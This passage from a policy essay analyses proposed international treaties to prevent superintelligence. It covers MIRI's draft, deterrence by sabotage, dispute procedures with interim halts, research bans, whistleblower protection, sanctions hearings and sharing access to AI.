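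Even an authorised attack must respect the laws of war. Amazon's cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were attacked in 2026, and ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) examines whether they were lawful targets. Before striking, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a site serves military action, and must otherwise treat it as civilian. A commercial laboratory training a forbidden model might have no military function. Even if it did, the harm to civilians could make the attack unlawful if the laboratory shared a building with the servers of hospitals and banks. Under the MIRI draft, parties are to minimise such harm "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives commanders a lot of discretion.

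### Deterrence without a treaty body

States might not need any of these institutions if they already had reason to stop one another. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival project that seems close to superintelligence. Sabotage would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks and missile strikes. Governments that expected this would not race. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War nuclear stalemate in which each side threatened to retaliate if attacked. Under MAIM, however, a state would strike before its rival had attacked anyone.

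*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that much of what this requires already exists. Intelligence agencies routinely spy on rival laboratories, and military hackers prepare attacks on foreign computer systems. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that states need an exact red line. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it.

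If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, a minimal treaty would be enough. The parties would agree roughly which projects are intolerable, keep a hotline open and let some information through. Each would enforce the limit out of self-interest, so enforcement would not depend on a council that could deadlock or be blocked by a veto. But they also say that, while minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty, more stable ones include verification and enforcement. Their argument therefore supports starting with a minimal treaty more than it supports keeping the treaty minimal.

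MIRI doubts that the threat would work. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. Companies approach that point gradually, with no obvious moment for a rival to intervene, and by the time they reach it there may be little time left. Sabotage is also more likely to delay a project than to end it. In two war games that the essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept advancing, though more slowly. The proposal is also circular, because states would need inspections to know when to attack, but they are expected to get those inspections by threatening to attack. MIRI would set the red line earlier, at something spies can see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips.

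The more serious objection is that MAIM could cause a war by mistake. In a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the political scientist Michael Mazarr doubts that either power could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might misread what it saw.

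Suppose that one in twenty suspected projects is close to superintelligence, and that analysts recognise 90% of these dangerous projects but misjudge 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 200 suspected projects, they would correctly identify nine and wrongly accuse nineteen. If the government attacked every project they accused, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones. Better inspection would help more than better weapons, because if analysts misjudged only 1% of the harmless projects, they would wrongly accuse about two instead of nineteen.

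Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, but it doesn't show that announcing a policy of pre-emption makes mistakes less likely. Their escalation ladder is a better reply, because a government that begins with a small cyberattack gives its rival a chance to explain or back down before anyone launches a missile.

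That reply holds only while measures short of missile strikes, such as sabotage, still work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who otherwise see promise in deterrence, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only missiles would be left and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Mazarr recommends much of that resistance. He wants the United States and China to harden, hide and disperse their AI projects, and to promise not to attack each other's. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment would be worth a war. If he is wrong, hidden and dispersed data centres would badly undermine a treaty, because inspectors could not find the chips either.

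Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviews the debate and gives rough odds for each step of deterrence, assuming the United States is in the lead. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless at 70%. If China did expect this, there is a 60% chance that it would sabotage American projects enough to delay them by six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25%. These figures are personal guesses, but all three would have to be about 80% to give even a one-in-two chance, which is far too low for a mechanism on which everything else depends.

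Sabotage could still support a treaty that has good inspection. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a stable standoff requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to disrupt it. States can develop the means of disruption themselves, but it is hard for them to see enough by spying alone, and a treaty can give them that access. The prospect of sabotage therefore weakens the case for a council that commands force, but strengthens the case for inspections that the suspected state can't veto.

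### Three precedents

North Korea shows how little sanctions may achieve against a government that is willing to endure them. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed its first major sanctions, in Resolution 1718, only after that test. Neither these sanctions nor the much harsher ones that followed made North Korea give up its weapons. The United States had considered bombing North Korea's main reactor in 1994, but a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718 as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty, and they admit that the penalties were not enough.

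The UN Security Council acted only after North Korea had a nuclear weapon, and the same delay would be fatal with superintelligence. But AI is easier to control in one respect, because North Korea could mine its own uranium and make its own plutonium, while it can't make advanced AI chips. An embargo that began before it had many chips would do far more than sanctions that began after a test.

Syria shows that proof of a violation may not lead to punishment. After a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, the United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The Security Council resolved to impose measures if Syria broke its promises. Syrian forces kept using chlorine, and used sarin again in 2017. International investigators identified the government as responsible, but Russia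 used its veto to block sanctions and then to end the investigation. The convention's members suspended Syria's voting rights only in 2021. The only quick penalty was air strikes, which the United States carried out in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France, without the Council's authorization. The strikes left the government in power and Russia still able to veto Council action.

If an AI treaty sent violations to the Security Council for a fresh vote, a permanent member could veto sanctions, as Russia did for Syria. The procedure used for Iran would have worked better, because Russia could not have vetoed sanctions that returned automatically. Russia had little to fear from Syrian chlorine, but a superintelligence in a client state might threaten the state's protector as well. A protector that believed this would have good reason to allow sanctions. The United States or China,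 however, would not need a protector if it violated the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most encouraging case. It required its parties to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and banned trade in those chemicals with non-parties, though a non-party could be exempted if it showed that it was following the rules. In 1990 the parties also set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes, and China and India joined soon afterwards. The parties now include every UN member and have phased out nearly all of the chemicals, without an international force or a decision by the Security Council.

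The ozone treaty's trade limits worked because a country that stayed out lost its suppliers and customers, and because companies could sell it substitutes that were almost as good as the banned chemicals. An AI treaty could offer access to today's models and supervised computing, but a government that wants superintelligence for military dominance won't regard that as a substitute. A secret training run also leaves no evidence comparable to what cheating on the ozone treaty left in the air. Scientists noticed in 2018 that one banned gas was rising unexpectedly, and traced much of the rise to eastern China, where emissions then fell.

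China's chip industry may be the most important difference. The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes Chinese progress in copying the supply chain as slow, and China still can't match the best foreign chips. But Huawei already sells AI chips made in China without ASML's most advanced machines, and a project could reach a cap as low as MIRI's without the best chips. If a Chinese chip did one-third of the work of an H100, 3,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in twelve days, and Huawei already makes far more than 3,000. A coalition without China could use export controls to limit the size of Chinese projects, but not to enforce that cap. China could also supply other non-parties, and an embargo would threaten it less as its factories improved. The trade limits that worked for ozone could work for AI only if China joined the treaty and refused to sell its own chips to non-parties.

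## Settling disputes before they become crises

Under any treaty with inspections, governments will sometimes accuse one another of violations that never happened. Baker and colleagues describe how an honest operator could prompt such an accusation. Inspectors who estimate how much computing a site has done must assume that its chips run efficiently, because otherwise a cheat could run its chips more efficiently than assumed and hide the extra work. An honest operator whose chips run less efficiently then can't account for all the work that inspectors think took place.

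Suppose inspectors assume that each of an operator's 1,000 H100s performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, when the chips actually perform 30% fewer. After 40 days, the operator would have just over 10²⁴ FLOP unaccounted for, enough for a training run at MIRI's cap. Baker and colleagues suggest using realistic efficiency estimates and helping operators to reach them, which would shrink the gap but probably not close it. The treaty therefore needs a way to clear such an operator before its accusers impose sanctions or attack.

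### Facts, meaning and response

Whether a forbidden training run took place is a question of fact, which engineers can usually answer if they can examine the chips, the operating records and any saved models. The best body for this is a small technical panel that the parties appoint before any dispute arises. The panel should report what happened and how sure it is, and let others decide the consequences.

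Two governments may also agree on what a laboratory did but disagree about whether the treaty forbids it. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* website defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters by a search or learning method. A laboratory might make a stronger model by averaging the weights of several existing ones, which takes little computation and arguably involves no search. More inspection wouldn't settle that dispute, but a standing commission in which the parties' experts meet regularly could, and it could also clarify the definition for everyone else. Similarly, the draft lets scientists and companies ask its research division whether planned research is allowed, which may prevent disputes.

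Arbitrators or a court are better suited to disputes about a response, such as whether a sanction was justified. The government that imposed the sanction can't credibly judge its own case, and its allies on a council may not be much more credible. The two sides choose arbitrators for a single case, while a court has permanent judges. Both are slow, but this matters less once the suspected project has stopped.

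### Article XI of the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose one procedure for all these disputes. A government with a concern notifies the accused government, the head of the technical body and the council. The accused government must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for a similar explanation, but Scher and colleagues halved that because AI develops quickly.

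If the accuser isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the council to help resolve the matter and can request a challenge inspection. The council shares what it knows and may ask the technical body to collect documents, hold closed meetings of experts and recommend a solution. If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring and use its limited powers over hardware, sanctions and force.

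The procedure sets no deadlines after the fifth day. Under the technical report's consensus rule, neither the United States nor China can lose a case without voting against itself. The website version avoids this by using majority voting, but governments may vote with their allies even on purely technical questions.

Article XI doesn't stop the suspected work while the case is open, but other articles do in some situations. Under Article IV, a government that discovers an illegal training run must halt it. The technical body can also pause an approved run that shows worrying abilities, but in the technical report either council member can veto that pause. Article VII of the website version goes further by requiring chips to be switched off if inspectors can't verify what the chips are doing. This is close to an automatic halt, but it covers only sites that a government has declared.

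Parties can also take protective actions at any point during the case. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. A treaty could still make it unlawful for one party to attack another while a case is open, but the draft doesn't.

### How often states agree to dispute clauses

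Many treaties have no dispute procedure. In *Dispute resolution provisions*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) reports that only about half of a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security contain any dispute clause. The share is less than a third for environmental agreements and about twice that for human rights agreements. Some of these clauses only encourage friendly negotiation, while others require the parties to accept a ruling.

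*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) describes an earlier version of the sample, which had 145 agreements, only 25 of them on security. States were more likely to include a dispute clause when they faced uncertainty or had an incentive to cheat. An AI treaty would involve both, so a dispute clause would fit the pattern. But the study coded the texts of agreements, so it can't show how well the clauses worked.

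Koremenos also tested whether states rely more on arbitrators and courts when a treaty specifies less. One measure of completeness had a fairly strong negative correlation with this reliance (−0.45), as expected, but a simpler measure had almost none (−0.03). This is weak evidence, but the idea is plausible. For example, a compute cap should leave judges less to interpret than a ban on "unacceptable risk".

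In *The Cost of Credibility*, the legal scholar Andrew Guzman explains why states usually avoid mandatory dispute settlement. A mandatory clause gives states more to lose by violating a treaty, so they are more likely to comply. But when a violation happens anyway, the clause leaves the parties worse off as a group. For an AI treaty, the benefit of better compliance could be enormous. That favours a mandatory clause, but only if a ruling can arrive before the disputed AI project finishes.

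### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The United States and the Soviet Union handled disputes about their 1972 treaty on missile defences through a Standing Consultative Commission. Officials from the two countries met in private, normally twice a year, to discuss compliance and ambiguous situations. The commission had no independent members and couldn't issue a ruling that either government opposed.

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of each country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 the United States detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia. The American commissioner told his Soviet counterpart that it broke the treaty, according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Soviet Union replied that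 the radar was for tracking spacecraft, which the treaty permitted.

Both governments knew that the radar existed, so the dispute was about its purpose. An internal Soviet note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, acknowledges that the radar's position and direction contradicted the treaty, but Moscow kept denying the violation. In July 1988 it offered to dismantle the radar if the United States observed the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. A Soviet negotiator also suggested that the two countries run the radar together to track objects in space, but the American negotiator insisted that it be dismantled, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*.

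According to Asia Times, the dispute stalled a review of the treaty that August, and the United States began to tie progress in other arms talks to resolving it. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation in October 1989, more than six years after the Americans had spotted the radar. *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (Los Angeles Times, 1989) reported that the Soviet Union was by then about to dismantle the radar.

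Diplomacy worked in the end, and the treaty survived. But the two sides had time to argue for six years because such radars take years to build, and this one never entered service. A 12-day training run would probably finish before a commission that met twice a year held its next session.

Richard Perle, then a senior Pentagon official, called the commission "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and added, "The problem is violations" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*). But Washington may deserve some of the blame. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, argues that the Reagan administration played down the commission's role and that public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder. Even with better relations, a commission of the two rivals could not have overruled a government determined to deny the facts. An AI treaty could still use such a commission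 to interpret its definitions, as long as an independent panel established the facts.

### The International Court and the WTO

The Chemical Weapons Convention also encourages its members to take suitable disputes to the International Court of Justice. Scher and colleagues based part of Article XI on the same passage but left out the court. The court can hear a case only if both states have accepted its authority, either for that dispute or in advance. A clause in the Genocide Convention gives this consent in advance, but the United States and China both opted out of it when they joined. Both would have to accept the court's authority before it could rule on a dispute between them under an AI treaty.

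The court can act quickly in urgent cases. In 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The court ordered a delay within about a day, but Arizona executed him anyway. In March 2022 it ordered Russia to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, 18 days after Ukraine had brought the case, and Russia continued the invasion. The court could issue an order in time to stop some AI projects, but it has no way to shut down the chips itself if a state ignores the order.

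*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends learning from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members agreed to binding rulings on trade disputes. A panel hears each case first, and the loser can appeal to the Appellate Body. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) notes that this body has not heard an appeal since 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses can therefore keep the ruling from becoming binding by filing an appeal that nobody will hear.

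The United States did this in a dispute with China over clean energy tax credits. China complained in March 2024 and won in January 2026. The United States appealed the following month, according to South Centre's *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (2026). In the 22 months between complaint and ruling, 1,000 H100s could have completed more than 50 training runs at MIRI's cap.

American officials say the WTO's Appellate Body invented obligations that members had never accepted. According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, they also complained that it missed its 90-day deadline and that judges kept hearing cases after their terms had ended. On 24 November 2026, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the body's vacancies, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*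 (2026).

At the same meeting, the United States opposed Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs. That objection can only delay the case, because a second request succeeds unless every member opposes it. But appointing appeal judges requires every member's agreement. The parties to an AI treaty should appoint panel members and substitutes before the treaty takes effect, and state that they serve until replaced.

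The WTO's procedure hasn't collapsed completely. Pahis finds that between 2020 and 2022 some governments appealed to the empty court, while others used arbitration or didn't appeal. A group of members has agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined. Voluntary arbitration helps governments that want a settlement, but it gives no protection against one that wants to delay.

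### Halting the project while the case is open

The usual answer to this delay is an interim halt, in which the accused stops the suspected work at once while the case proceeds. If the suspicion proves false, the owner receives compensation. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is a precedent. It lets a warship board a foreign ship that it suspects of piracy, but entitles the ship to compensation if the suspicion was unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it.

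The timeline below compares two procedures for handling an illegal run of 10²⁴ FLOP at a declared site with 1,000 H100s. The run began two days before the first alarm. The left-hand procedure follows Article XI and assumes the council agrees to an inspection after only three days. The right-hand procedure adds an automatic halt and deadlines for each body.

| Days after alarm | Article XI as drafted | With an interim halt |
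|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accuser gives notice; run is 17% complete | Accuser gives notice, which triggers the halt |
| 1 | Run continues | Inspectors confirm that training has stopped at 26% |
| 5 | Explanation due; run is 60% complete | Explanation due; run is still at 26% |
| 6 | Accuser requests an inspection | Technical panel begins examining the site |
| 9 | Council approves the inspection | Panel continues its work |
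| 10 | Inspectors enter after the run has finished | Panel continues its work |
| 21 | No deadline for a ruling | Panel reports the facts |
| 51 | No deadline for a ruling | Commission settles any dispute about meaning |
| 365 | No deadline for a ruling | Arbitrators settle claims about sanctions or compensation |

If the panel clears the site on day 21, its 1,000 chips will have been idle for 20 days. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the owner would be due about $1.4 million. Compensation for 100,000 chips would be $144 million, which is large but affordable for governments. Halts are also a much better response to weak evidence than attacks. In the earlier example, analysts wrongly accused 19 harmless projects. If each had 1,000 chips, compensating all of them for a 20-day halt would cost about $27 million.

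Inspectors could halt a training run without closing the whole site by limiting the connections between chips, as the website version of the draft allows. Customers could then keep using existing models, which would reduce both the harm and the compensation. Inspectors would also have to seal every saved copy of the partly trained model, since the operator could otherwise finish the run elsewhere.

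A poor country might not report a real danger if accusers always had to pay when they were wrong, but if a common fund always paid, a government could harass its rival at no expense. A reasonable compromise is for the fund to pay unless the panel finds that the accuser invented or concealed evidence. Repeated halts would also need a limit. If each country could face 20 halts a year, the number of challenge inspections MIRI allows, and each halt lasted 20 days, a rival could keep one important site closed all year. Once the panel has cleared a site, another halt there should require new evidence.

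Money can't make up for every mistaken halt. A military that loses the use of its computers during a crisis can't recover the lost time, so governments may insist on exemptions for such sites. Governments that would reject a 20-day halt might accept a shorter one, with inspectors whom both sides had approved in advance.

The method is weakest against a secret data centre, because inspectors can't confirm a halt at a site they can't enter. A demand to halt would still be useful, since the accused government would have to open the site or refuse. As with refused inspections, the parties could treat a refusal lasting more than 48 hours as a violation. In return, they would promise not to take protective action against any site where inspectors had confirmed a halt. An accuser would have less reason to break that promise than to abandon talks while the project was still running.

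## Protecting the rights of people, firms and states

Only governments can bring a dispute under Article XI of the MIRI draft. A scientist whose research becomes a crime, or a company whose code leaks after an inspection, would have to persuade a government to bring one for them, and the only government willing to listen may be the one harming them. The table lists who could be harmed, the safeguards that MIRI and others propose, and how each safeguard could fail.

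| Who | Possible harm | Safeguard | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Their work becomes a crime | A narrow ban, with advance answers on what is legal | Officials can widen the ban overnight |
| People under surveillance, including whistleblowers | Officials question and track them, or punish them for speaking | Confidential reporting, a ban on retaliation, asylum | The accused government learns who spoke |
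| Firms | Inspectors see their code and data | Supervised access, and a ban on removing data | An inspector remembers an idea, or rivals receive the reports |
| States without frontier AI | They lose access to useful chips and models | Shared computing and approved models | Suppliers cut them off for unrelated reasons |

### Research that becomes illegal

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on better AI chips, better ways to manufacture them, and methods for training a model across scattered sites that inspectors might miss. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, stays legal. The treaty's research division sorts restricted work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish.

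Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defend it partly because it protects privacy. If algorithms keep improving, ordinary computers will eventually be able to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those computers or give up on the treaty. If a good gaming computer does one-tenth of the work of an H100, matching the draft's limit of sixteen H100s with one such computer would take a 160-fold gain in efficiency. That would take about 4.6 years at the threefold annual rate, or 2.2 years at the tenfold rate. Monitoring several thousand specialists now would be far less intrusive than monitoring everyone's computers later, but governments might end up doing both if the research ban only slowed progress.

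The boundary of the ban is also hard to draw. A scientist who finds a cheaper way to train a medical model may have found a cheaper way to train any model. The draft therefore requires governments to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. However, the head of the technical body can move the boundary without waiting for the council, so a legal project could be banned within a day. The penalties could include prison, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A treaty with such penalties should at least forbid governments from punishing research that was legal when the scientist did it.

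### Free speech and free science

American courts might not allow the ban. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a government order that blocks publication in advance. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher draw from that case the rule that the government must show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

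The closest precedent for an AI ban is from 1979, when a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Mark and Scher point out that the government could prove what a hydrogen bomb does, while nobody has demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The case also shows how easily such a ban can fail, since a single publisher outside the court's reach can end the secrecy.

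Limits on models have a better chance in court than limits on papers. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, an academic, challenged a rule that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a federal court agreed that the program was protected speech. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not model weights, which only a machine can use. They think a licensing system for models could survive if it had clear standards, quick decisions and court review, and if the government had to justify each refusal. *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (Salib, 2024) goes further and places what AI systems write in less protected categories of speech. That would help a government defend limits on models, but not a research ban, which restricts what people write. All of this is tentative, and MIRI's page for *Constitutional Law and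 AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), which presents this analysis, describes it as a starting point outside the team's expertise.

A treaty can't override the US Constitution. If an American court struck down the research ban, the United States would be in breach while China could keep enforcing its own, and better algorithms would keep making the compute cap less effective. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by restricting publication and funding. Restricting funding is safer in the United States, because a government has much more freedom to choose what it funds than to control what people publish.

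Scientists have sometimes kept results secret without a law requiring it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and others withheld results that would have helped anyone building an atomic bomb, including a measurement showing that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists got that measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but they could never get enough of it. Szilard had to persuade only a small community, whereas about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and companies compete to hire those with the best ideas.

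### Surveillance and whistleblowers

American and Chinese officials would carry out Article IX's interviews, job tracking and audits, and the version on the *If Anyone Builds It* website would add tracking of researchers' whereabouts. The number of people affected depends on which groups governments include. The top AI companies have a few thousand technical staff, hardware companies employ around a million people, and Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

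A researcher's home government may oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct. This could protect an American engineer from a bullying Chinese interviewer, but it could also keep a Chinese engineer from admitting anything in front of a Chinese official. A dissident who fled China to work at a Canadian laboratory could face questions from the Chinese government, which would also receive records of where they work. Baker and colleagues suggest using interviewers from third countries, which would reduce both dangers if the interviewers kept personal details from the American and Chinese governments.

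Article X protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, along with their family and close associates. Governments may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, and companies can't use confidentiality agreements to silence them. Other parties must offer them asylum and help them travel safely. Nuclear safeguards have no such rules, so someone who reports a nuclear violation depends on their own country's law.

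Article X requires the technical body to keep whistleblowers' identities secret, but a later paragraph undermines this protection by saying that the body gives the United States and China all the information it receives and "does not filter or withhold" any of it. If an engineer in Shanghai reported a hidden data centre, the technical body would have to choose between the two rules. Even a report without a name might identify the engineer if only five people knew about the site. The treaty should exempt whistleblowers' reports from automatic sharing and let the technical body pass on only what inspectors need to find the site.

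Asylum for whistleblowers has precedents in American law. A 1949 law let in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to Soviet scientists. But asylum helps only whistleblowers who can leave their country. The draft forbids governments to restrict their movement, but the council decides whether a government has broken that rule, and in the technical report the United States and China can each veto the finding. Scher and colleagues also considered paying whistleblowers, but left this out of the draft because it might look like paying citizens to betray their countries.

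### The risk of authoritarian abuse

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse centralised computing, the monitoring of AI training and the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is much more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, possibly permanently. The treaty would avert this by preventing the development of superintelligence. They also note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research.

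*Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on the book's website, adds that states have banned chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and that a ban on superintelligence would apply to governments too. It also argues that a ban today needn't intrude much on ordinary people because advanced AI still requires huge numbers of specialised chips.

The comparison with a company's superintelligence is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the company could control the superintelligence, which MIRI thinks very unlikely with current methods. For someone who shares MIRI's view, the danger of extinction justifies the treaty, and the danger of a corporate dictatorship adds little to the case for it. Nobody knows whether any company will build a controllable superintelligence, but a repressive government could misuse a list of researchers as soon as the treaty took effect.

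Scher and colleagues propose narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. But two governments that both wanted more surveillance could easily agree to it. An expiry date on the power to track individuals would be a useful addition. If the power lapsed every three years unless the review conference renewed it, officials would have to show what it had achieved. Chip inspections could continue without interruption, since they reveal much less about individuals.

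### A fair hearing for people under sanctions

Sanctions can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In October 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a resident of Saudi Arabia, as an associate of Osama bin Laden. All UN members had to freeze his money, and the European Union passed a regulation to do so, but nobody showed him the evidence. In 2005 a lower EU court rejected his challenge, reasoning that EU states must obey the Security Council.

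The EU's top court ruled in Kadi's favour in September 2008. Its press release, *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (European Court of Justice, 2008), explains that the judges reviewed only the EU's regulation and left the UN resolution in place. They accepted that governments must freeze money without warning, because the owner could otherwise move it, but held that governments must then give their reasons as soon as possible and let the owner respond. The court left the freeze in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

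The Security Council created an ombudsperson for this sanctions list in December 2009. Anyone on the list can ask the ombudsperson to review their case. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect unless all fifteen members of the committee vote to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the Security Council. According to the United Nations, petitioners succeeded in 70 of the first 100 completed cases. This shows that people need a way off the list, although some of the 70 listings may have been justified when they were made, since the ombudsperson considers whether a listing is still justified.

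The remedy is slow, and governments can obstruct it. The UN removed Kadi from its list in 2012, and the European Court of Justice gave its last judgment in the litigation in July 2013, almost twelve years after the listing. The United Nations (2021) reported that one government said it would stop the ombudsperson from meeting a petitioner in person, so they had to speak by video.

An AI treaty could let governments act first and hold a hearing soon afterwards. Suppose the treaty's council accuses a chip dealer of supplying a secret project. Governments could freeze the dealer's accounts that day, give reasons within a week and provide a hearing within a month before a reviewer who can see the secret evidence. If governments refuse to show the reviewer their evidence, the freeze should end. This would sometimes give a guilty dealer access to their money again, but without a hearing, European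 courts might strike down the sanctions against innocent and guilty dealers alike.

### Company secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality, because inspectors who visit chemical plants could learn industrial secrets. Inspectors may collect only the information they need. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a special commission handles disputes about leaks. The organisation that employs the inspectors isn't liable for what its staff disclose.

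The convention also lets a government limit what inspectors see during a challenge inspection. The government may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way. Because states have been reluctant to request these inspections, nobody knows how well this would work in a real dispute. The United States ratified the convention on the condition that no chemical sample leave its territory for testing, which makes it harder for other countries to check the results.

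AI inspectors would find it harder to respect such limits, because they come to examine the computers themselves, whereas a computer covered up at a chemical plant may have nothing to do with the suspicion. The MIRI draft requires the operator to show the technical body all its code and data for every training run that needs approval. The operator can supervise and log this access, and inspectors may not take storage devices away. But a new training method may be simple enough for an inspector to memorise, and the log would not reveal this.

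The promise to share everything with the United States and China would expose more confidential information. If a French company declared a training run, both governments could receive details of its methods, although France would have no seat on the council. The two governments need to know whether the run broke the rules, and the technical body could tell them that without describing the code. They may not trust such a short answer, so the treaty could let them see more only when they had a specific suspicion. It could also require them to compensate the company if its secrets reached a competitor.

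### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A separate treaty already covers some of these rights. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation distinct from the EU, has drawn up a convention to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention requires governments to assess the risks of AI systems and provide remedies for people whose rights those systems violate.

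The convention is not yet in force. The Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, in May 2026. The Council of Europe says the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its own member states. The EU isn't a member state, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from countries that are.

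Even once it is in force, the convention would offer little protection against surveillance under an AI safety treaty. A government doesn't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, although those activities must still respect international human rights law. It doesn't cover national defence at all. Governments would almost certainly classify searching for secret superintelligence projects as national security. The convention also deals with harm from AI systems, so it wouldn't apply when an official questions a scientist without using one.

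An AI treaty should state its own rules on hearings and surveillance, with no general exception for national security, because existing human rights law leaves a gap. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows limits on speech only if they have a basis in law and are necessary for a purpose such as national security. The United States has ratified the covenant, but China has only signed it.

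### Access to useful AI

Poorer states could lose useful AI under a treaty even if they had no part in creating the danger. MIRI treats access to chips and supervised computing mainly as an incentive to join. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) instead make sharing AI's benefits one of the treaty's main aims, with possible protocols on access and income. They argue that everyone should share the gains because the gravest risks affect all of humanity.

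The difference between access as an incentive and access as a right matters most when a supplier wants to end it. A supplier can withdraw an incentive whenever it no longer needs the other state's cooperation, or for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The American order of 2026 that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models shows how suddenly this can happen. If access were a right, the supplier would first have to show that the other state had broken the treaty.

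A broad right to AI technology, including chips, would be dangerous. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Iran has cited it for years to defend enriching uranium, which can also produce material for a bomb. A state with a right to AI chips could use the same argument to defend building a large cluster. It would be safer to give states that follow the rules a right to use approved models and supervised computing, but not to own the hardware. This would still give other states a reason to join.

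Even that promise would mean little to people without an internet connection. Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite figures showing that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe. They also mention a proposal for AI companies to give away profits above a set level, for example 1% of the world's economic output. That threshold is now more than $1 trillion a year, far above what any company earns, so a company would have to give money only if AI made it enormously rich. Cass-Beggs and colleagues think companies are more likely to accept such a commitment before they have the money. Poorer states need help sooner, so the treaty would also require a fund with fixed contributions from its richest members.

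### National police or international officials
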